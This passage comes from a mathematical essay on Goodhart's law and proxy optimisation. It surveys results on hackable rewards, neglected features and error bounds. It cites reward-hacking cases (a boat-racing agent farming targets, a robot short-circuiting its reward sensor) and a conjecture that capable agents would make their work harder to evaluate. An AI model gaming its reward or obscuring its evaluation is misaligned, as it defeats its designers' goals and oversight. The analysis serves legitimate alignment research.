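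always has the same sign as E_β[G] − c, so as β increases it would be positive, then negative, then positive. An extension of Descartes' rule of signs implies that such a sum cannot change sign more often than its coefficients do when arranged in order of score. If it changes sign equally often, the signs also come in the same order. Since g rises and then falls, the coefficients change sign at most twice, and if they do so twice the order is negative, positive, negative. The dip is therefore impossible, and mean true utility has at most one peak and no trough.

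With a finite set of scores, mean true utility peaks at an intermediate pressure if two conditions hold. It rises at first if proxy score and true utility have positive covariance under the reference distribution. It eventually falls towards its limit if outcomes with the highest score are worse on average than those with the second-highest, because at very high pressure nearly all the probability is on these two scores. Both conditions hold in the three-outcome example.

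A single-peaked g is sufficient but not necessary. With the same four utilities as before but equal reference probabilities, mean true utility rises steadily from 0.5 to 2, because no low-utility level ever gets most of the probability.

The condition matters for deciding when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the pressure by finding where the rate of change is zero. In the four-level case, this method could select the trough at β ≈ 15.8. Stopping at the first peak would avoid the trough but miss the better outcome beyond it. When g has a single peak, the first peak is the best point on the path.

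Checking that condition at the top of the range is hard because, as Gui and colleagues show, little can be learned about very high ranks from a limited sample. If a defect affects only the top millionth of ranks, it can change the result of best-of-n by at most 0.1% of the range of true utility at n = 1,000, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000,000. True utility that is still rising at the largest n tested may therefore fall at a larger n.

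### Hackable proxies

So far the optimiser has followed one path. A proxy is safe on every path if no increase in its expected score lowers expected true utility. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this condition for *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable.

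A constant proxy is unhackable because no change of policy can raise it. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward is also unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable proxies over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, if the true reward is not itself constant.

The proof is simplest when a policy may choose randomly between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. If a mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both its expected rewards increase linearly with λ. Any other policy X has the same proxy reward as the mixture at some λ = a, and the same true reward as the mixture at some λ = b. If a were less than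 b, switching from X to the mixture halfway between a and b would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If a were greater than b, switching from that mixture to X would do the same. Unhackability rules out both cases, so a = b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The argument also applies to probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. If neither M nor G is constant, M is unhackable over all such distributions only if M = cG + d for some constants c > 0 and d.

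Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to policies that randomise afresh at every step, and to any set of policies that contains an open region, however small. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy therefore does not help. However, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently, for example by treating two policies as tied when the true reward ranks one above the other.

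One example is a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, and the robot chooses which rooms to clean without randomising. Switching to a plan with a lower proxy score then loses at least one point, and the kitchen can add back at most one, so the owner never prefers the lower-scoring plan. If the proxy counts only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values it less.

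Randomness makes even the two-room proxy hackable. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first has a higher expected proxy score (1 versus 0.9) but a lower expected true value (1 versus 1.9).

Optimising the two-room proxy may still do no harm. If the robot starts by cleaning each room independently with probability one-half, Boltzmann weighting raises the probabilities of cleaning the attic and the bedroom but does not change the kitchen's. The covariance between proxy and true value then equals the variance of the proxy score, and mean true value rises from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever falling. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that an optimiser is unlikely to meet, and they stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

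### Paths that turn at a boundary

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They consider an agent that learns a policy by trial and error in an environment with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by a list of numbers giving how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible lists form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

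An optimiser that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest first crosses the interior in a straight line. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises along this line. When the path reaches a face, it cannot continue straight, so it follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls. The path turns again at each new face, and the true reward may switch between rising and falling.

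True utility can rise before it falls even in two dimensions. Suppose a repair shop has up to 5 hours a day for sales calls and repairs. The proxy gives 2 points for each hour of calls and 1 for each hour of repairs, but true utility counts only the hours of repairs. The shop starts with one hour of each. The fastest way to raise the proxy score is to add two hours of calls for every hour of repairs, until the shop reaches its 5-hour limit with 3 hours of calls and 2 of repairs. After that, it can raise the score only by replacing repairs with calls, until it spends all 5 hours on calls. The proxy score goes from 3 to 8 to 10, while true utility goes from 1 to 2 to 0.

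The covariance identity can be read geometrically in a similar way. The correlation between the score and the utility is the cosine of the angle between them, after subtracting each one's mean and weighting each outcome by its current probability. In the three-outcome example, this angle grows from 34° at β = 0 to 144° at β = 3. In the polytope, the angle between the two rewards stays fixed, and the path changes direction because of the boundary.

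Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward falls after rising in small simulated environments, including grids with and without a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies at different angles to the true reward. They then increased the optimisation pressure in two ways, one of which was a form of Boltzmann weighting applied to each action. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it does not estimate how often the fall occurs with proxies that people design or learn from data.

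They also derive a rule for stopping before the fall, which requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as a step's gain in the proxy, divided by the distance moved in the polytope, is below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. (The length counts only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which policies can move.) This ratio equals the length of the proxy vector times cos φ, where φ is the angle between the step and the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, so the step is sure not to reduce the true reward only if φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is at least sin θ.

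In the repair shop, the proxy vector has length √5, or about 2.24, and the angle to the true reward is 63.4°, so the threshold is 2. The ratio is above the threshold on the first leg, at 2.24, and below it on the second, at 0.71. The rule therefore stops the shop at 3 hours of calls and 2 of repairs, where the true reward peaks.

The rule can stop optimisation too early, because it guards against every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If sales calls were what mattered, the angle would be only 26.6°, well within the same bound, but the rule would still stop the shop at 3 hours of calls when it could have had 5. In the experiments the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, with smaller losses when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues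 describe the rule as most useful where avoiding the drop is essential.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the bound θ, in which case the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy takes each action, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

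## Proxies that leave something out

In the repair shop, the proxy gave repairs half the weight of sales calls. Many proxies give some things no weight at all. A paper count, for instance, doesn't measure how original the papers are.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of the unconstrained variables, the result may be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted. Russell gave no proof, and "often" leaves open when the extreme values do harm.

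### Features, lower bounds and costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. They describe each outcome s by a list of L numbers, or *features*, each measuring something that people want more of. The model has four parts:

- Each feature i has a lower bound b_i, the lowest value it can take.
- A cost function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. An outcome is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so once resources run out, more of one feature means less of another.
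- True utility G is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature.
- The proxy M depends on fewer than L of the features, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those. The others are the *neglected* features.

The optimiser moves the world along a continuous path of feasible outcomes, and the proxy score approaches the highest feasible level. These are the model's only assumptions about the path.

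The feasible set is closed because C is continuous. It is also bounded, and therefore compact, if each feature has an upper limit when all the others are at their lower bounds. Raising the others only increases C, so no feasible outcome can exceed that limit. All the examples below have such limits, so each has a proxy optimum.

### Why neglected features end at their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 concerns a path that converges to some outcome s*. At s*, every neglected feature is at its lower bound.

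To prove this, suppose some neglected feature k is still above b_k at s*. Lowering it slightly, without going below b_k, leaves the proxy score unchanged and brings the cost strictly below zero. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase in one of the proxy's own features then keeps the cost at or below zero. The new outcome is feasible and scores higher than s*. That is impossible, because the scores along the path approach the highest feasible level and M is continuous, so no feasible outcome can score higher than s*.

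The same exchange shows that every proxy optimum has the neglected features at their lower bounds, whether or not a path leads there. The theorem therefore also holds for Boltzmann weighting on a compact feasible set, provided the reference distribution gives every neighbourhood in the set positive probability. As β rises, each neglected feature tends to its lower bound.

The proof never uses the true utility G. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it therefore covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want. Suppose true utility is x, the proxy is y, and both use up the same resources. The optimiser ends with x at its lower bound, however closely x and y were correlated beforehand.

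Pushing an omitted feature to its lower bound need not be bad, even when people value that feature. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit of resources from x to y always raises true utility by 1, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility, even though it puts x at its lower bound.

### When the loss can be arbitrarily large

Theorem 2 adds a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, that guarantees harm if the lower bounds are low enough. For every number u, the set of outcomes with C(s) ≤ 0 and G(s) ≥ u must be compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either violates the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or makes G(s) less than u.

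If Compactness holds, then for any number u, any incomplete proxy and any neglected feature k, there is a level B such that if b_k is below B, true utility ends up no higher than u. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily large, provided the neglected feature can fall far enough.

The proof uses the exchange from Theorem 1 again. Feature k has a lowest value on the compact set of affordable outcomes with utility at least u, and B can be that value. Now take the outcome with the highest proxy score among the feasible ones in this set. If b_k is below B, feature k is above its lower bound at that outcome, so lowering it slightly frees resources for a feature in the proxy. Some feasible outcome therefore scores higher than every feasible outcome with utility of at least u. Any path whose score approaches the maximum must eventually pass that level, and from then on its utility is below u. (If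 no feasible outcome has utility of at least u, there is nothing to prove.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also argue the converse, that if Compactness fails, an optimiser can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to a fixed level. They give three conditions that together are sufficient for Compactness. Utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature, the marginal cost of every feature stays above some positive number, and the utility gained per unit of extra cost shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. The third condition can hold because people care less about each further unit, or because each further unit costs more.

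### A system that recommends content

The paper's main example is a system that ranks videos or posts for users. True utility is the sum of four features, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that includes only revenue and quality. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the optimisation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The loss also appeared with every other pair of features as the proxy.

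Suppose the lower bounds are all zero and the proxy is revenue plus quality. Revenue and quality start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a true utility of 16. The squares add up to 80, below the limit of 100, so some resources are unused. The system can raise revenue and quality to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two features, which brings true utility to 19.5. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by lowering diversity or well-being. If the system treats the two features in each pair alike, true utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5, and then declines. At the proxy optimum, revenue and quality are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and true utility is 14.1.

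This example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as doing so. A sum of squares increases with a feature only when the feature is non-negative. Below zero, pushing well-being further down would use up resources instead of freeing them. If the lower bounds were −14, the proxy optimum would therefore still have diversity and well-being at zero. No feature could go below −10, so arbitrarily large losses are impossible in this example.

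The example needs negative values to count differently against the budget of 100. Suppose each unit below zero frees one unit of the budget. The system could then set diversity and well-being to their lower bounds of −14 and raise revenue and quality to 8 each, since 64 + 64 − 14 − 14 = 100. True utility would be −12, and lowering the bounds would reduce it further.

### A budget line under Boltzmann weighting

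Neither theorem gives a speed, but Boltzmann weighting does. Suppose someone divides a whole budget of 1 between x and y, so that x + y = 1 and neither is negative. The proxy is M = x and true utility is G = 4xy, which peaks at 1 for an even split and is zero at both ends. The reference distribution is uniform along the line.

Since x = 1 − y, the weighting makes the density of y proportional to exp(−βy) between 0 and 1. Its mean is

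E_β[y] = 1/β − 1/(exp(β) − 1).

The second term soon becomes negligible as β grows, so the mean of the neglected feature, E_β[y], shrinks roughly as 1/β. Mean true utility is 4(E_β[y] − E_β[y²]), which is about 4/β − 8/β² for large β.

| β | Mean of y | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

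True utility never rises here because the reference distribution is already balanced between x and y. If it favoured y instead, with density proportional to exp(5y), mean true utility would start at 0.49, rise to 0.67 at β = 5 and fall back to 0.49 by β = 10. Spending more on x helps only until it corrects the initial imbalance.

Neglected features disappear more slowly in the recommendation example with lower bounds of zero, because the edge of its feasible set is curved like the disc's. With a uniform reference distribution, mean diversity falls only as 1/√β and is still about 0.2 at β = 100.

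### Neth's objections to Compactness

Theorem 1 establishes that neglected features go to their lower bounds. To conclude that optimising the proxy is harmful, one must also show that those lower bounds are bad. Neth argues that Compactness is the wrong condition for showing this, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Suppose people care equally about two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty, so that true utility is x + y. The feasible outcomes are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature is negative, which form a compact set. The best outcome has x and y both at about 3.32, with a utility of about 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, maximising it gives y = 0 and x at about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

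This is a clear loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where utility is 4. Compactness alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when a lower bound is low enough. In this example, starting from (2, 2) leads to a loss once y can fall below about −0.26.

Requiring compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If G never falls below some number, setting u to that number makes the condition G(s) ≥ u exclude nothing. This leaves every outcome that meets the resource constraint, ignoring lower bounds on the features, and that set is not compact because the features can decrease without limit. But there may well be a limit to how bad outcomes can get, and proxies can still fail when there is one. If we replace x + y with 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))), true utility stays between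 0 and 1 and ranks all outcomes as before. The optimiser still goes to the same corner, and moving there from (3, 3) still lowers true utility.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible outcome that maximises true utility has at least one neglected feature above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, all the neglected features are at their lower bounds in any proxy optimum, so under Minimal Balance no proxy optimum maximises true utility.

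Minimal Balance is independent of Compactness. The rescaled utility between 0 and 1 satisfies Minimal Balance but violates Compactness. For an example that satisfies Compactness but violates Minimal Balance, suppose the constraint is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy neglects x. Increasing x uses up so much of the limit of 20 that the best outcome has x = 0, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

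Almost everything people do falls short of the best possible outcome, so falling short of it is a mild failure. *Actual Balance* compares the result with the starting point s0 instead. It holds if some neglected feature is above its lower bound in s0, and every feasible outcome with that feature at its lower bound is worse than s0. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the proxy optimum is worse than the starting point. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because a best outcome is at least as good as s0 and so cannot have that feature at its lower bound.

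In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds from every starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the best outcome without beauty has a utility of 4.25, below the starting value of 6, but it fails at (2, 2). Actual Balance therefore distinguishes the two cases, which Compactness could not do.

Both conditions also depend on less information about the utility function than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which outcomes are best, and Actual Balance only on how outcomes rank. Rescaling utility can change Compactness even when the ranking stays the same.

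Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the recommendation example, the starting utility was 16. An outcome with no diversity could have the other three features at about 5.8 each, for a total utility of 17.3. Giving up diversity alone therefore need not make things worse, so Actual Balance fails. The same is true of well-being. But optimising the proxy removes both features, which lowers utility to 14.1. It is enough that every feasible outcome with *all* the neglected features at their lower bounds is worse than the starting point. Neth's informal explanation of Actual Balance describes this weaker condition.

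Even the weaker condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since Theorem 1 supplies the only other step, so the main question is how often the condition holds. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so removing everything a proxy omits would make things worse. This is convincing for a department that stops caring at all whether its papers are significant, but less convincing when designers left out a feature because it hardly mattered.

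Neth also defines two measures of the loss from optimising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the proxy optimum. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting point minus that of the proxy optimum. In the example, ideal proxy loss is 2.40 from any start, while actual proxy loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If finding and maximising the true utility function would itself use up some utility, doing so is worthwhile when that amount is less than the ideal proxy loss. These definitions assume a single proxy optimum. If several tie, Neth suggests using the worst.

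### Do real proxies leave things out like this?

Critics on AI safety forums have objected that the model's result is built into its assumptions. The model assumes that every feature uses up resources, which makes trade-offs unavoidable, and that the optimiser can vary each feature freely within the budget. In reality, many things people value are hard to separate, because an optimiser chooses actions and each action affects many features together. The more features a proxy includes, the harder it becomes to raise all of them while ruining the rest.

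The objection is sound if the link between features limits what is feasible. Suppose that on the budget line, any amount of x comes with at least half as much y. The highest feasible x is then 2/3, with y at 1/3, and true utility at the proxy optimum is 0.89 instead of zero. Theorem 1 does not apply, because lowering y further is impossible even though it would save resources.

The critics accept that a more capable optimiser may find ways to break such links. If it could reduce y to a tenth of x, true utility at the proxy optimum would be 0.33. They think the outcome depends on whether proxies become more accurate faster than optimisers learn to vary linked features independently, and they do not claim to know which will be faster.

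A related objection is that a learned proxy is rarely blind to a feature and more often gives it the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, have the best reply to this. They study proxies that are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature people care about, and so can differ from true utility only in how they trade features off. Optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the outcomes where raising one feature means lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, for a bounded feasible set, some proxy of this kind leads to a true utility of η or less exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. (The frontier here includes limit points that the feasible set may lack.)

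Their example is an AI system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. The system has accurate data on the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and its proxy increases with both. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely, because that outcome is on the frontier and some proxy that increases with both ranks it highest.

The example with happiness and beauty shows how large the error in the weights must be. Let the proxy be ax + y, where the correct value of a is 1:

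| Weight on x (a) | Proxy optimum (x, y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on x does very little harm. Someone who starts at (3, 3) ends up worse off only if the weight is more than four times too high. If it is nineteen times too high, the result is the same as leaving y out, even though the proxy still increases with y.

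Small errors in the proxy's weights matter far more on a straight budget line. If the proxy there is 1.01x + y, the highest score is at x = 1, where true utility is zero, so a 1% error in the weights leads to the same limit as ignoring y. Approaching that limit takes more optimisation pressure, however, because each unit moved from y to x raises the score by only 0.01. Mean true utility falls to 0.32 at β = 1,000, compared with β = 10 when the proxy was x alone.

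Including every feature does not make a proxy safe, and how much it helps depends on the shape of the feasible set. Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful proxies exist, and say that estimating how likely they are would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Their theorem also limits the harm. In the example with happiness and beauty, the worst point, (0, 0), is not on the frontier. Every point on the frontier has a utility of at least 4.25, so no proxy that increases with both features can leave someone who started at (2, 2) worse off.

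An optimiser may also give some weight to what its proxy omits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. In the adapted model, an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and its designers evaluate only some of them. The agent's weight on each dimension is λ times its weight in the evaluation plus 1 − λ times the designers' true weight. Wang and Huang prove that unevaluated dimensions never get more effort than would be best for the designers, and get strictly less under some further conditions.

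The shortfall can be moderate. In an example with two equally important dimensions, the designers evaluate only one, at its correct weight, and quality in each is the square root of effort. With λ at one-half, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension and 20% into the other, and total quality is about 5% below its maximum. As λ approaches 1, the unevaluated dimension's share of effort approaches zero and the loss approaches 29%. Wang and Huang remark, without proof, that when effort on an evaluated dimension also improves an unevaluated one, the distortion is smaller but disappears only if the correlation is perfect.

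### What the model leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about the long run. Theorem 1 allows an optimiser to improve true utility for decades before the decline begins, or to reduce it from the first step. Deriving a rate requires further assumptions, such as a reference distribution and a scale for the proxy score in the Boltzmann example. The theorems also assume that the proxy stays fixed, but people can update their proxies as the world changes. Events unrelated to the optimiser might also keep neglected features away from their lower bounds, though Neth thinks it unwise to count on this.

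The model also leaves out strategic behaviour, so nobody games the measurements and the optimiser does not interfere with how people score it. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by putting more effort into the work. More capability could then make its designers worse off, even though the agent would have more resources to devote to every feature. They have only a partial argument for such a threshold, because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of interfering keeps rising with capability.

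## How bad the proxy's best point can be

In the example with happiness and beauty, the proxy optimum was worse than one starting point, better than another, and well above the worst point. A proxy optimum can be bad in several senses, and each needs its own argument.

### Four grades of failure

- Below the best: some other feasible outcome has a higher true utility.
- Below the start: the true utility of the proxy optimum is lower than the mean under the reference distribution.
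- No better than unrelated: optimising a score that has nothing to do with true utility would do at least as well on average.
- The worst point: no feasible outcome has a lower true utility.

Suppose there are 1,000 feasible outcomes. Nearly all the reference probability is on 98 ordinary ones, each with a true utility of 0.6, so the mean true utility starts at about 0.6. The other 902 each have a tiny reference probability.

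| Number of outcomes | True utility | If one of these is the proxy optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | It is the best outcome |
| 98 | 0.6 | It is below the best |
| 100 | 0.3 | It is also below the start |
| 800 | 0 | It is also no better than unrelated |
| 1 | −1 | It is the worst point |

If a proxy's scores are assigned at random, with no relation to true utility, its best point is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 outcomes. The expected true utility of that point is therefore the average over all 1,000, about 0.09.

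Any of the 1,000 outcomes, including the one in the first row, could have the highest proxy score, and Boltzmann weighting would move all the probability to that outcome in the limit. The collapse alone therefore doesn't determine which of the four grades that outcome has.

The order of the middle two grades can also change. Here the reference distribution favours outcomes that are much better than average, so optimising an unrelated score gives a worse result. If the reference distribution were poor and most feasible outcomes were good, optimising an unrelated score would usually improve on it.

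Optimising an arbitrary objective rarely leads to the worst point. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) places pairs of reward functions on a scale from ranking policies in the same order to ranking them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs are near the middle, where the two rewards are roughly unrelated. In the table, a score assigned at random has a one in 1,000 chance of putting the worst point first.

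Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the collapse to prove the mildest grade of failure, in which the trained model falls short of the best available answer. A developer trains a language model on a weighted sum of criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. As the KL penalty shrinks, the model's answers concentrate on the best one for those weights. If users turn out to need different weights, and a different answer is best for them, the trained model does worse than a system that keeps the full range of answers and chooses among them once the weights are known. The trained model may still be better than the untrained one by the users' weights, so a stronger conclusion would need another premise.

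### A bound from the largest error

Suppose the proxy and true utility differ by at most ε at every feasible outcome. Let x* be a proxy optimum and x° an outcome with the highest true utility. Then

G(x*) ≥ M(x*) − ε ≥ M(x°) − ε ≥ G(x°) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x* maximises the proxy. The true utility of x* is therefore within 2ε of the best.

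The worst outcome can therefore be the proxy's optimum only if the largest error, ε, is at least half the range of true utility. Adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which outcome it ranks highest, so we can choose the constant and multiplier that minimise ε before applying this condition.

A similar bound holds at every level of optimisation pressure. The mean proxy score never falls as pressure rises, so

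E_β[G] ≥ E_β[M] − ε ≥ E_0[M] − ε ≥ E_0[G] − 2ε.

Mean true utility can therefore fall at most 2ε below its starting value.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version for policies. If two evaluations of every policy differ by at most a fixed amount, the loss from optimising the wrong evaluation is also limited. When an agent collects reward at every step, small errors can accumulate. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1.

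The same reasoning applies to a model of flawed rewards that Gans uses. The reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is an answer's true acceptability, between 0 and 1, and s is a spurious feature that also raises the reward. If s is also between 0 and 1, the answer with the highest reward is at most (1 − α)/α less acceptable than the most acceptable one. With α = 0.8, the difference is at most 0.25. A completely unacceptable answer can get as high a reward as a perfect one, or higher, only if α is one-half or less.

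These guarantees are useful only if ε is small, and often it is not. All the examples in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) violate a uniform limit on the error, though the paper describes such a limit as seemingly natural. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high score while it lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. In such cases the error can be nearly as large as the range of reward.

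If the proxy's error has no limit, even an agent that distrusts its proxy risks a large loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case loss is then at least half the largest worst-case loss of any policy. They pair each possible true reward with its mirror image, in which 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. For any error in the first case, some error in the second produces the same observed rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

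For example, suppose the observed rewards of two options are 1 and 0. Always choosing the first option loses nothing if the observations are right and 1 if they are reversed. Tossing a coin loses one-half on average either way. This result covers every conceivable error, including a complete reversal, so it does not imply that a proxy with some real connection to true utility will do so badly.

### Errors that look small

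Whether an error is large or small depends on the range of true utility that the optimiser can reach. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a reward function is multiplied by a tiny positive number, the result is numerically very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Optimising one therefore leads to the worst policy according to the other. In this case, the range of true reward is as tiny as the error ε.

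Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which the range of true utility is much narrower than it first appears. An agent moves among three states, and its true utility is its long-run average reward per step. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success, say 1 in 100. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal, where the reward is, say, 100. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

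The best policy is to always move on. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to reach the intermediate state and stay there forever, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives the correct reward in every state except the intermediate one, which it scores at +1 instead of −1. This error of 2 is small relative to the range of rewards, −1 to 100, but it makes the worst policy optimal under the proxy. Staying in the intermediate state now scores 1 per step, while always moving on scores 101/102, or about 0.99. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, because the true averages that the agent can achieve range only from −1 to 0.97, and the agent can spend all its time in the state with the error.

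People could easily introduce this error, because they value the intermediate state as a step towards the goal. Marklund and colleagues analyse a reward model that learns from comparisons between single steps. If people judge each step partly by what it is likely to lead to, the learned score of a state reflects its future prospects as well as its own reward. With the transition probabilities above, optimising that score produces the worst policy whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.01.

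The example depends on a very rewarding state that the agent cannot visit often and an unrewarding step towards it that the agent can repeat indefinitely. Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. Marklund and colleagues do not consider this catastrophic, but they suggest the same dynamic could be more serious outside games. Their proof that the optimum is the worst policy covers only the three-state example.

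### Errors that are small on average

Developers often measure a proxy's error as an average over typical outcomes. A small average still allows a very large error on outcomes that are rare before optimisation.

The model with one good answer and K equally overrated bad ones, due to Dandapanthula and colleagues, shows how large the effect can be. The good answer has a true utility of 0 and a proxy score of 0. Each bad answer has a true utility of −1 and a proxy score of γ, which is positive, so the proxy overrates it by 1 + γ. Let p be the total reference probability of the bad answers. Under Boltzmann weighting their share becomes

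p exp(βγ) / (1 − p + p exp(βγ)),

which reaches one-half at β = (1/γ) ln((1 − p)/p).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error is only p(1 + γ)² = 0.004. Yet the bad answers have 2% of the probability at β = 3, 13% at β = 5, half at β ≈ 6.9 and 96% at β = 10. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to answers with the lowest possible true utility.

Subtracting a constant from the proxy can reduce its largest error to (1 + γ)/2, which is 1 in this case. This is more than half the range of true utility, as the 2ε bound requires. As γ shrinks towards zero, the largest error approaches half the range, so no weaker condition on the error would rule out the worst point. The collapse needs more pressure at smaller γ, because the halfway point is proportional to 1/γ. At γ = 0.01 it is about 691.

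Making the proxy more accurate on average helps little, because the rarity of bad answers gives only weak protection. If the bad answers become a thousand times rarer, the mean squared error falls to 0.000004, but the halfway point only doubles, to about 13.8.

(In this model the correlation between proxy and true utility is −1, which a large enough sample would reveal. Adding a common mediocre answer with a lower proxy score than the good one can make the correlation positive, as in the three-outcome example, without changing the limit.)

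Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the average error. They take mean true utility, subtract 1/β for each nat of KL divergence, and compare the result of optimising the proxy with the result of optimising true utility at the same β. The loss is at most β/2, times the variance of the error under the reference distribution, times the largest factor by which optimisation multiplies any outcome's probability. (This factor is the largest one found while gradually changing the proxy into true utility.)

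At the halfway point in the example, the variance is only 0.004, but each bad answer has become 500 times as likely. The bound is therefore about 6.9, and the actual loss is about 0.9. A small average error would protect against such losses only if it were small enough to offset this 500-fold increase. One remedy, called envelope sampling, is to check the proxy on outcomes that optimisation might make common.

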